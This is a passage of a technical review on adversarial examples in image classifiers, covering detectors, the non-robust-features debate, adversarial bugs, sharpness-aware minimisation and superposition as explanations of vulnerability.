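Researchers still propose detectors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, start from the observation that covering part of a natural image seldom changes a classifier's answer, while covering part of an adversarial example often does. They attribute this to adversarial examples lying close to the decision boundary. Their detector slides a small dark square across the image, and at each of $n$ positions records the probability $p_{ij}$ that the classifier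 gives to class $j$. It then computes the average entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big).$$

The score is 0 if the classifier remains certain throughout and 1 if it is always evenly split between two classes. The detector flags images with unusually high scores.

Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from nine standard attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD. They report accuracy above 62% in most cases and up to 96.5%. The lower figure is not much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time because they paired adversarial examples with their originals.

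None of the nine standard attacks takes the detector into account, so these figures don't show how well it would detect an adaptive attack. Such an attack looks feasible because the score $H$ is an average of smooth functions of the classifier's outputs, so an attacker can compute its gradient and use $H$ as $D$ in the formula above. Pushing the image further past the boundary might also lower the score, since the classifier would then be more likely to keep its wrong answer when the square covers part of the image.

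## Sorting by cause: predictive features or quirks of one model

A network may respond to an adversarial perturbation because it has learned a faint pattern that really does predict the label in natural images, or because its own training happened to make it sensitive to something meaningless. Knowing that the example lies off the data manifold doesn't distinguish these causes. Better training could remove a meaningless response without lowering accuracy, but a network that stops using a predictive pattern loses some accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results were an early hint that both causes are involved, since shared training images explained only part of the transfer.

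### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

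$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on natural images, but an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

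A small example, loosely based on a problem that Ilyas and colleagues analyse mathematically, shows why training favours such features. Suppose each image has only two coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After rescaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89, so the second is the better predictor. It is also non-robust, because an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.2 can change its usefulness to −0.89, but can reduce that of the first only to 0.57.

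The most accurate classifier for this problem gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 40. It is right on 98.7% of clean inputs but only about 9% of inputs under attack. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right on 84.1% of clean inputs and 78.8% under attack. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it leads to the first classifier, while adversarial training leads to something close to the second. The tilt towards the faint coordinate removes most of the errors on clean inputs, so this is not tilt type 2.

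A non-robust feature is useful only on average, so it can also mislead a network on individual clean images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the main comparison, 4.28% of the images were classified correctly only by the adversarially trained network, and 10.00% only by the ordinary one. Filtering out the finest detail corrected 31.8% of the errors that only the ordinary network had made. Any two networks disagree about some images, so non-robust features may not explain all of the 4.28%.

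### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The definitions don't show that real photographs contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the training images.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each image. In one version $t$ is random. In the other it is the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
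3. Use PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 to perturb the image so that the network assigns it to $t$.
4. Label the perturbed image $t$.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, then test it on clean test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. But the new network got 63.3% of the clean test images right with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

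In the next-class version, every training image labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible content would call the cats in the test set deer and get almost nothing right. Only the perturbations connect the training images with real deer. Since the new network recognised many clean images correctly, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class. If PGD had exploited a meaningless quirk of the first network, learning that quirk would not have helped the new one recognise clean images.

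Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment, using in step 1 an adversarially trained network, which such small perturbations rarely fool. The new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, but rose to 65.5% when they shifted the test labels by one class. It had therefore learned the shifted labels, such as "deer" for cats.

The version with random targets is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. PGD can change a robust feature only slightly, but it moves the feature towards the class that becomes the label, which creates a weak correlation between feature and label where there was none. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features from the random-target data and reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images. The same method gave 6.81%, below chance, with the next-class data. Robust features therefore account for part of the random-target result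 but cannot explain the next-class result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 wrongly labelled images, without perturbations, reached 49.7% on the clean test set. On this view, the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and the new network recovers some of the features the old one learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the relabelling experiment, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this agrees with their explanation, because recovering the old network's features helps with clean images only if those features are predictive. But if any set of labels from a trained network would give a similar result, the relabelling experiment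 would reveal little about perturbations.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations for which the relabelling experiment fails. The method uses the network under attack, $f$, and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. At each step the attack lowers

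$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class $y$. Changing a feature that all the networks have learned would raise the second term, so the attack has to exploit a weakness specific to $f$.

With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against $f$ but only 0.8% of the time against a newly trained network that wasn't used to build the attack. Ordinary PGD succeeded 99.6% and 52.1% of the time against the same two networks. Nakkiran then ran the relabelling experiment with next-class targets. Training on the non-transferring examples gave 2.5% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 23.7% for the PGD examples. $f$ assigned the labels in both cases, so Wallace's leak through the labels can't be the whole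 explanation for the success with PGD.

A toy problem shows that such weaknesses can arise without any faint predictive pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. After the network had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changes of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

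Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. Take a robust feature $\phi$ and a function $q$ that is zero on every natural image but large a short distance away. The sum $\phi + q$ equals $\phi$ on all natural images, so it is exactly as useful, but an attacker can reverse it through $q$. The definition therefore counts the sum as a non-robust feature, even though its vulnerable part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, but the relabelling experiment distinguishes them from features whose vulnerable part is predictive, because a new network would learn nothing about clean images from perturbations that change only $q$.

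In their response, Engstrom and colleagues say they meant that fixing a model's bugs would leave the vulnerability that comes from predictive features, not that all adversarial examples come from such features. Nakkiran's experiments are consistent with that claim. Their argument that their next-class data taught a network more about non-robust features than about robust ones is less secure. They base it on the network scoring 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, but in Nakkiran's replication with $L_\infty$ perturbations the order was reversed, at 23.7% and 40.4%. The network, distance and budget all differed, so which kind of feature dominates seems to depend on the set-up.

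### Filtering non-robust features out of the data

If non-robust features cause vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues built such a "robust" dataset with the help of an adversarially trained network. Let $g(x)$ be the output of its last hidden layer. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated image and altered it by gradient descent to solve

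$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

They then gave $x_r$ the label of $x$. What remains of the starting image is unrelated to that label, so the only predictive features should be those the adversarially trained network uses.

| Training | Clean accuracy | $L_2$ budget 0.25 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
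| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control used an ordinary network for $g$. Training on the resulting "non-robust" dataset gave 87.68% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Changing the data alone can therefore make a network considerably more robust, though much less robust than adversarial training does.

### Are non-robust features separate from what people see?

A network might recognise dogs by the texture of their noses. An attacker could alter this texture with small changes, even though people also use the nose to recognise dogs. Alternatively, the network might rely on an artefact of the dataset that has nothing to do with dogs. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, investigated whether networks learn non-robust features, such as the texture, that are entangled with robust ones, such as the nose.

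They trained networks on relabelled data, where mainly non-robust features predict the label, and tested them on images filtered to keep only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. When the new labels were random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 21% and 24% for all the filtered test sets built from adversarially trained networks. To rule out the leakage Goh had described, they also shifted the labels by a fixed rule, which makes the robust features point to the wrong class. Accuracy was then 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected by chance, but 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. These results suggest that the two kinds of features are entangled, though the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak.

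Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside classification. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar representations; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion modelling. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

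Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised learning and not truly useful. The dispute is partly about words, since Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as the ability to predict labels. The experiment also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. An image in the non-robust dataset mostly looks like its unrelated starting image, and little in training without labels would lead a network to pick out the faint pattern that goes with the label. The result suggests that an engineer can reduce reliance on non-robust features by changing what the network has to learn, but Li and colleagues did not find that this alone gives robustness.

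### A score for single adversarial examples

The relabelling experiment needs a whole dataset of adversarial examples and gives one result for all of them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, wanted to sort individual examples. They call an example an adversarial bug if it doesn't rely on adding or removing predictive features.

Their method trains four more networks with the same design, data and procedure as the attacked network, but with different random starting weights. Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the average of the four networks' class probabilities. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an altered version $x'$ that the attacked network assigns to class $t$, the score is

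$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are identical. The denominator is the average of this distance between clean images of class $y$ and clean images of class $t$. Suppose this average is 0.75 for cats and deer. If perturbing a cat image moves the four networks' probabilities by 0.03, the score is 0.04, so the perturbation has little effect on their output. A score of 1 would mean that the networks' probabilities for the altered cat differ from those for the original as much as a real deer's do on average.

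Crawford and colleagues assume that a perturbation has changed features of the data if the other networks' predictions change substantially. Otherwise, they assume the attack has mostly used some other weakness. They justify this with earlier findings that networks with different starting weights often end up with similar decision boundaries. They acknowledge that the assumption probably fails for some designs and datasets, especially if performance varies a lot between training runs. They also think bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum.

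To check the score, they repeated both relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10:

| Perturbed training images | Clean accuracy, random targets | Clean accuracy, next-class targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Built not to transfer, by Nakkiran's method | 11.3% | 7.8% |

A second check applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. Both checks support the score at its extremes, but neither shows where to draw the line between a bug and a feature-based example.

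### What the shares do and do not allow

Crawford and colleagues then attacked an ordinary network with PGD and measured the share of successful examples that were bugs, meaning they scored below 0.05. The share fell as the attack got stronger, from 51.4% at a budget of 1/255 to 32.3% at 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255.

These are shares of successful attacks, so their base differs between networks and budgets. At 8/255, the share was 26.1% for an adversarially trained network and 0.1% for the ordinary one. It would be wrong to conclude that adversarial training creates bugs. The attack defeated the ordinary network on almost every image and the adversarially trained one on only 38.4%. Multiplying each share by the failure rate, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, gives a rough estimate of the share of all test images for which the attack ended in a bug:

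| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on a robust dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% × 33.5% = 17.2% | 9.2% × 20.9% = 1.9% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% × 96.3% = 31.1% | 8.0% × 92.5% = 7.4% | – | 27.8% × 57.8% = 16.1% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% × 99.3% = 10.3% | 1.8% × 99.3% = 1.8% | 29.8% × 21.2% = 6.3% | 22.6% × 90.7% = 20.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% × 99.3% = 0.1% | 0.0% × 99.4% = 0.0% | 26.1% × 38.4% = 10.0% | 6.4% × 98.0% = 6.3% |
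| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% × 85.8% = 15.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% × 98.6% = 2.3% | – |

The products are somewhat too high because the failure rate includes images that the network gets wrong without an attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained network, which misclassifies 12.2% of clean images.

For the ordinary network, the estimate rises from 17.2% at 1/255 to 31.1% at 3/255 and then falls, whereas the raw share only falls. At 3/255, the adversarially trained network failed on only 16.8% of images, counting failures of every kind, so it must have had fewer bugs than the ordinary network. This supports Crawford and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as making features more robust.

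Even the corrected figures don't measure how many bugs exist. Every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a larger budget can't remove any bugs. PGD keeps raising the network's confidence in the target class after the label has changed, and with a large budget it usually does so by altering predictive features. Nakkiran's attack, which avoided those features, succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255, though against a network of a different size. The 0.1% therefore describes what PGD tends to find, and a defender can't take it as evidence that a network has no bugs at that budget.

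### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Crawford and colleagues noticed that bugs sit in narrow dips of the loss. Slight random changes to the image quickly raise the loss for the wrong class, whereas the loss around feature-based examples is about as flat as around natural images. This suggested trying sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights $w$ whose loss stays low when the weights themselves shift slightly:

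$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|e\| < \rho} L(w+e, x, y)\Big].$$

The formula resembles adversarial training, except that it perturbs the weights, within a limit $\rho$, instead of the image. SAM was already known to give some robustness to very small image perturbations without lowering clean accuracy, and other researchers had suggested that it did so by encouraging more robust features.

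SAM cut the share of bugs from 51.4% to 9.2% at a budget of 1/255, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. To see whether the features had also become more robust, Crawford and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the attacked network when the attack followed the gradient of the four other networks. By this measure, the features were no more robust after SAM than after ordinary training. The average $L_2$ size was 0.38 in both cases, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.65 after ordinary training, 0.59 after SAM and 1.03 after adversarial training.

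Removing bugs therefore helps only while the budget is too small to change features. At 3/255, the estimated rate of bugs fell from 31.1% to 7.4%, but the overall failure rate fell only from 96.3% to 92.5%. PGD evidently now succeeded by changing features on most of the images where it had previously produced a bug. At 8/255, the network trained with SAM had 0.6% robust accuracy. SAM may still be worth using, since it reduces accuracy only slightly, but a system that has to withstand attacks at the usual budgets also needs adversarial training or another defence that makes it rely less on non-robust features.

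Randomly transforming the input would probably undo many bugs too, since flips and crops often restored the original label. It would do little against ordinary PGD examples, most of which survived the same changes. An adaptive attacker could also average the gradient over the transformations to get around this defence.

### Why training on robust datasets fell short

Ordinary training on a robust dataset gives much less robustness than adversarial training, and stronger attacks widen the gap. Li and colleagues tested this using AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 3.52% after supervised training on one such dataset and 0.23% after contrastive learning. They suggested that robust features alone might not be enough, because some of the vulnerability comes from the model rather than the data.

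Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial bugs explain only part of the gap between training on a robust dataset and adversarial training, even if a robust dataset removes non-robust features but leaves bugs in place. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3/255, their network trained on a robust dataset failed on 57.8% of images, compared with 16.8% for their adversarially trained network. By the estimate above, bugs account for about 16 of the 57.8 percentage points. Without them, the failure rate would still be about 42%, so most of the gap must come from attacks that changed features.

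The robust dataset had apparently failed to exclude non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues checked this by using the newly trained network to build another dataset in the same way. If the network had learned robust features, the altered images should have come to resemble their newly assigned classes. Instead, they mostly still looked like the unrelated images they started from, as they do when an ordinary network is used.

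Entanglement may partly explain why adversarial training gives more robustness than ordinary training on a robust dataset. An image that shows a whole dog also shows the texture of its nose, so a dataset that preserves the robust feature also preserves the non-robust one, and ordinary training can use it. The images alone don't determine which features a network learns, and adversarial training works better because it penalises reliance on the texture. Ilyas and colleagues had found two further reasons for the gap in their own experiment. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, a network trained on robust data had 77.33% robust accuracy on its training images, 62.49% on new images filtered in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The first drop reflects imperfect generalisation, and the second reflects the difference between filtered and natural images.

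### Is transfer a fair proxy for cause?

Crawford and colleagues' score relies on the idea that examples that exploit predictive features transfer to other networks, while bugs don't. There is good evidence for a link between transfer and predictive features. New networks trained on Nakkiran's non-transferring examples learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on their next-class data and found that the designs that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to examples transferred from the original network.

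But an example can fail to transfer because the other network has not learned the same predictive feature. Springer and colleagues rebuilt test images from one network's features and showed them to an independently trained ordinary network. It classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from an ordinary network and 79.9% when they came from a slightly robust one. Ordinary networks therefore seem to differ considerably in the features they use. Li and colleagues found that examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer also depends on shared pretraining and training data, and warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a poorly matched pair of models. Crawford and colleagues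 avoid much of this problem by using the same design, data and procedure for all the networks.

The same choice creates the opposite problem. If all five networks overfit the same mislabelled images, they may share weaknesses unrelated to predictive features, and the score would classify examples that exploit those weaknesses as feature-based. Other causes could recur across networks, including superposition, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes as an explanation for adversarial examples.

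Comparing training methods is even harder, because the four networks used to compute the score change along with the attacked one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the image regions to which networks are sensitive under attack were hardly similar across different ordinary networks, but consistently similar across adversarially trained ones. If SAM also makes networks more alike, scores would rise even if the number of bugs stayed the same. The improvement in robust accuracy at 1/255 suggests that SAM removed some bugs, but the scores alone can't show how many.

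Transfer is therefore reasonable evidence about cause when the networks differ only in their starting weights, and weak evidence otherwise. A stricter test would train each network on separate images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, so that shared overfitting could not be mistaken for a shared feature. It would also run the relabelling experiment on the low-scoring examples that PGD finds by itself. Crawford and colleagues ran it only on examples built not to transfer.

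Transfer matters to a defender whatever its cause. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made against adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made against ordinary ones, and attributed this to a shared focus on the meaningful parts of an object. Adversarial training makes each network harder to fool, but an attacker who fools one has a better chance of fooling the others. A second adversarially trained network is therefore a less independent backup than its different design might suggest.

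## Interference between features as a cause

Networks can share a weakness just because they store features in a similar way. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, could produce such weaknesses. It also offers an explanation of what happens inside a network during an attack, which the distinction between predictive features and bugs does not explain.

### How features share dimensions

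In research on superposition, a feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction. Because a layer with $m$ neurons outputs $m$ numbers, at most $m$ of these directions can be at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks store more than $m$ features if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

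The simplest case is one neuron that stores two features, with A as the positive direction and B as the negative. If only A is present, with a value of 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.8. The next layer recovers A by applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and recovers B by flipping the sign first. This gives 0.8 for A and 0 for B, both correct. If B is also present at 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.3 and both readings are wrong. But if each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 0.01%, so sharing the neuron rarely causes errors.

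Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, so a fully active feature makes each neighbour look 31% active. In general, if feature $i$ has the value $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the reading for feature $j$ is

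$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is called interference. The network can remove small amounts of it by subtracting a constant before the ReLU.

An attacker can make the sum large. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Fully activating one of them raises the target's reading by 0.1, which the subtracted constant can cancel. Activating all 100 at 0.1 each raises the reading by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as fully activating the target would. Natural inputs almost never activate so many features together, so training puts little pressure on the network to prevent this. Goodfellow and colleagues use a similar sum over pixels to explain adversarial examples in linear classifiers.

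The size of the attacker's advantage depends on how the change is measured. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, attacking the target directly moves it by 0.1, while changing every feature moves it by 1.1. Under $L_2$, the 100 small changes have a total size of 1, and a direct change of that size would move the target just as far as they do. The best mixture of the two, with the same total size, moves the target by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. More generally, if $k$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all of them, itself included, add up to $k/m$. Ignoring the ReLU, an $L_2$ attack can then cause $k/m$ times the squared error that it could without superposition.

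This fits what Elhage and colleagues measured. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there were already good explanations that don't involve it.

### Changing superposition in toy models

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them as

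$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. They trained 30 models on data of increasing sparsity and attacked each with a single gradient step, whose $L_2$ size was 10% of the average input's. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability.

The one exception was a dip in vulnerability at the point where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't have a firm explanation, but the ReLU may be responsible. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other below zero, where the ReLU removes the effect, so an attacker can't use this interference to make an absent feature appear.

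They then tested the opposite direction by training models on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these models were less vulnerable than ordinary models and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference on average. Many of the adversarially trained models were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

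Adversarial training could have caused both the reduced superposition and the robustness in the second experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that one led to the other. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes the model drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels.

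The set-up makes this outcome hard to avoid. At 90% sparsity the attack's budget is about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm any weak feature. Dropping these features also adds little to the error, since a feature 30 times smaller contributes 900 times less to the squared error. They also don't predict a label, unlike non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. Elimadi's explanation is plausible, but a fairer test would need weak features that are useful enough for the task to be worth keeping.

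### How an attack uses the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked with a classification task in which they could compute the true label exactly. Each input lists amounts of evidence for $k$ classes, and the true label is the class with the most. A linear network has to squeeze the evidence into $m$ dimensions before it computes a score for each class. If $v_i$ is the direction in which it stores evidence for class $i$, and $w_i$ the direction from which it reads the score, the best $L_2$ attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

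$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

An example with three classes in two dimensions has $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0.71, -0.71)$, with each $w_i$ equal to $v_i$. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to class 3, which is neither the true class nor the target, and it accounts for half of the shift in the scores. Such changes look arbitrary to someone who sees only the input. If $v_3$ were $(0.71, 0.71)$ instead, the attack would not change the evidence for class 3.

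PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones. That is reassuring but not surprising, since in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is this same expression. The more informative experiment varied the number of classes per dimension:

| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
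| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that kept its true label.

Stevinson and colleagues also propose a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a layer together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same overlaps are vulnerable to the same perturbations even if their neurons are very different. Correlations in the data determine how similar the overlaps become. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% transferred.

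### Evidence from real networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could not set the level of superposition there. They could only test whether adversarial training reduces it, which they measured indirectly through the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each of the classifier's activations from a few of them. More superposition should make reconstruction harder. On ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, reconstruction error fell as the perturbations allowed in adversarial training grew larger.

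The fall may have other causes, though Gorton and Lewis could not think of any. Adversarial training might simplify a network's activations in some other way, for instance by removing fine detail that the dictionary can't capture. Sparse autoencoders are also imperfect instruments. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that versions whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

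Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as clean images in the network's last stage, which is consistent with an attack that works through many features at once. The fast gradient sign method increased the number of active features in that stage by only 2%.

The result was similar but weaker in a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small further, with and without attacks on its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The adversarially trained version had 2.65% lower reconstruction error, and it used 26% fewer dictionary features on sentences where it had to work out which of two people receives something.

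The main negative result comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If $p_i$ is the share of total activation that belongs to dictionary feature $i$, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

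If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower the number of features a network represents. The number fell in narrow networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but rose in wide networks and on easy tasks, up to twofold with two classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

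This doesn't necessarily contradict the ImageNet result, because a thousand classes require far more of a network's capacity than ten. But it does show that fewer features per neuron doesn't always mean more robustness. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, because $F$ measures how evenly activation is spread over the features, not how much their directions overlap. An adversarially trained network might store more features but arrange them in a way that is less vulnerable to attack.

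Another experiment by Stevinson and colleagues comes closest to a direct intervention in a real network. They placed a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer, a common image classifier, and varied the layer's width. When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

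Robustness hardly changed, however. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The figures also fit poorly with the superposition account, because removing most of the interference in this layer barely protected the network. Interference in earlier layers may have been enough for the attack to succeed, or the attack may have worked without any interference. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

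### A category or a mechanism?

Sorting examples by this cause would require measuring how much of the target feature's change came through other features that overlap it. In the three-class example, half of it did. In a real network the features and their overlaps are unknown, so there is no comparable rule for assigning an individual photograph to this cause.

Interference is more useful as a possible explanation for the split between predictive features and adversarial bugs. If the data lead networks to arrange features in the same way, an attack on one network would transfer to others and look as though it exploited a predictive pattern. The attack would fail on other networks and look like a bug if the arrangement instead depended on each network's starting weights.

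Gorton and Lewis use interference between features to explain Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling result. A perturbation towards "deer" weakly activates many features that overlap the network's deer features. If a new network arranges its features similarly, the same perturbation activates its deer features too, and training links them to the label "deer". A real deer then activates those features directly. This explanation holds only if the new network develops similar overlaps while learning from scratch on mislabelled images. Gorton and Lewis didn't test this, and a toy model with known features would be a good first test.

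The two accounts also disagree about what makes a feature non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on how the feature relates to the label under perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and non-robust in one where it interferes with them. If they are right, a wider network could keep some predictive features that adversarial training would otherwise remove.

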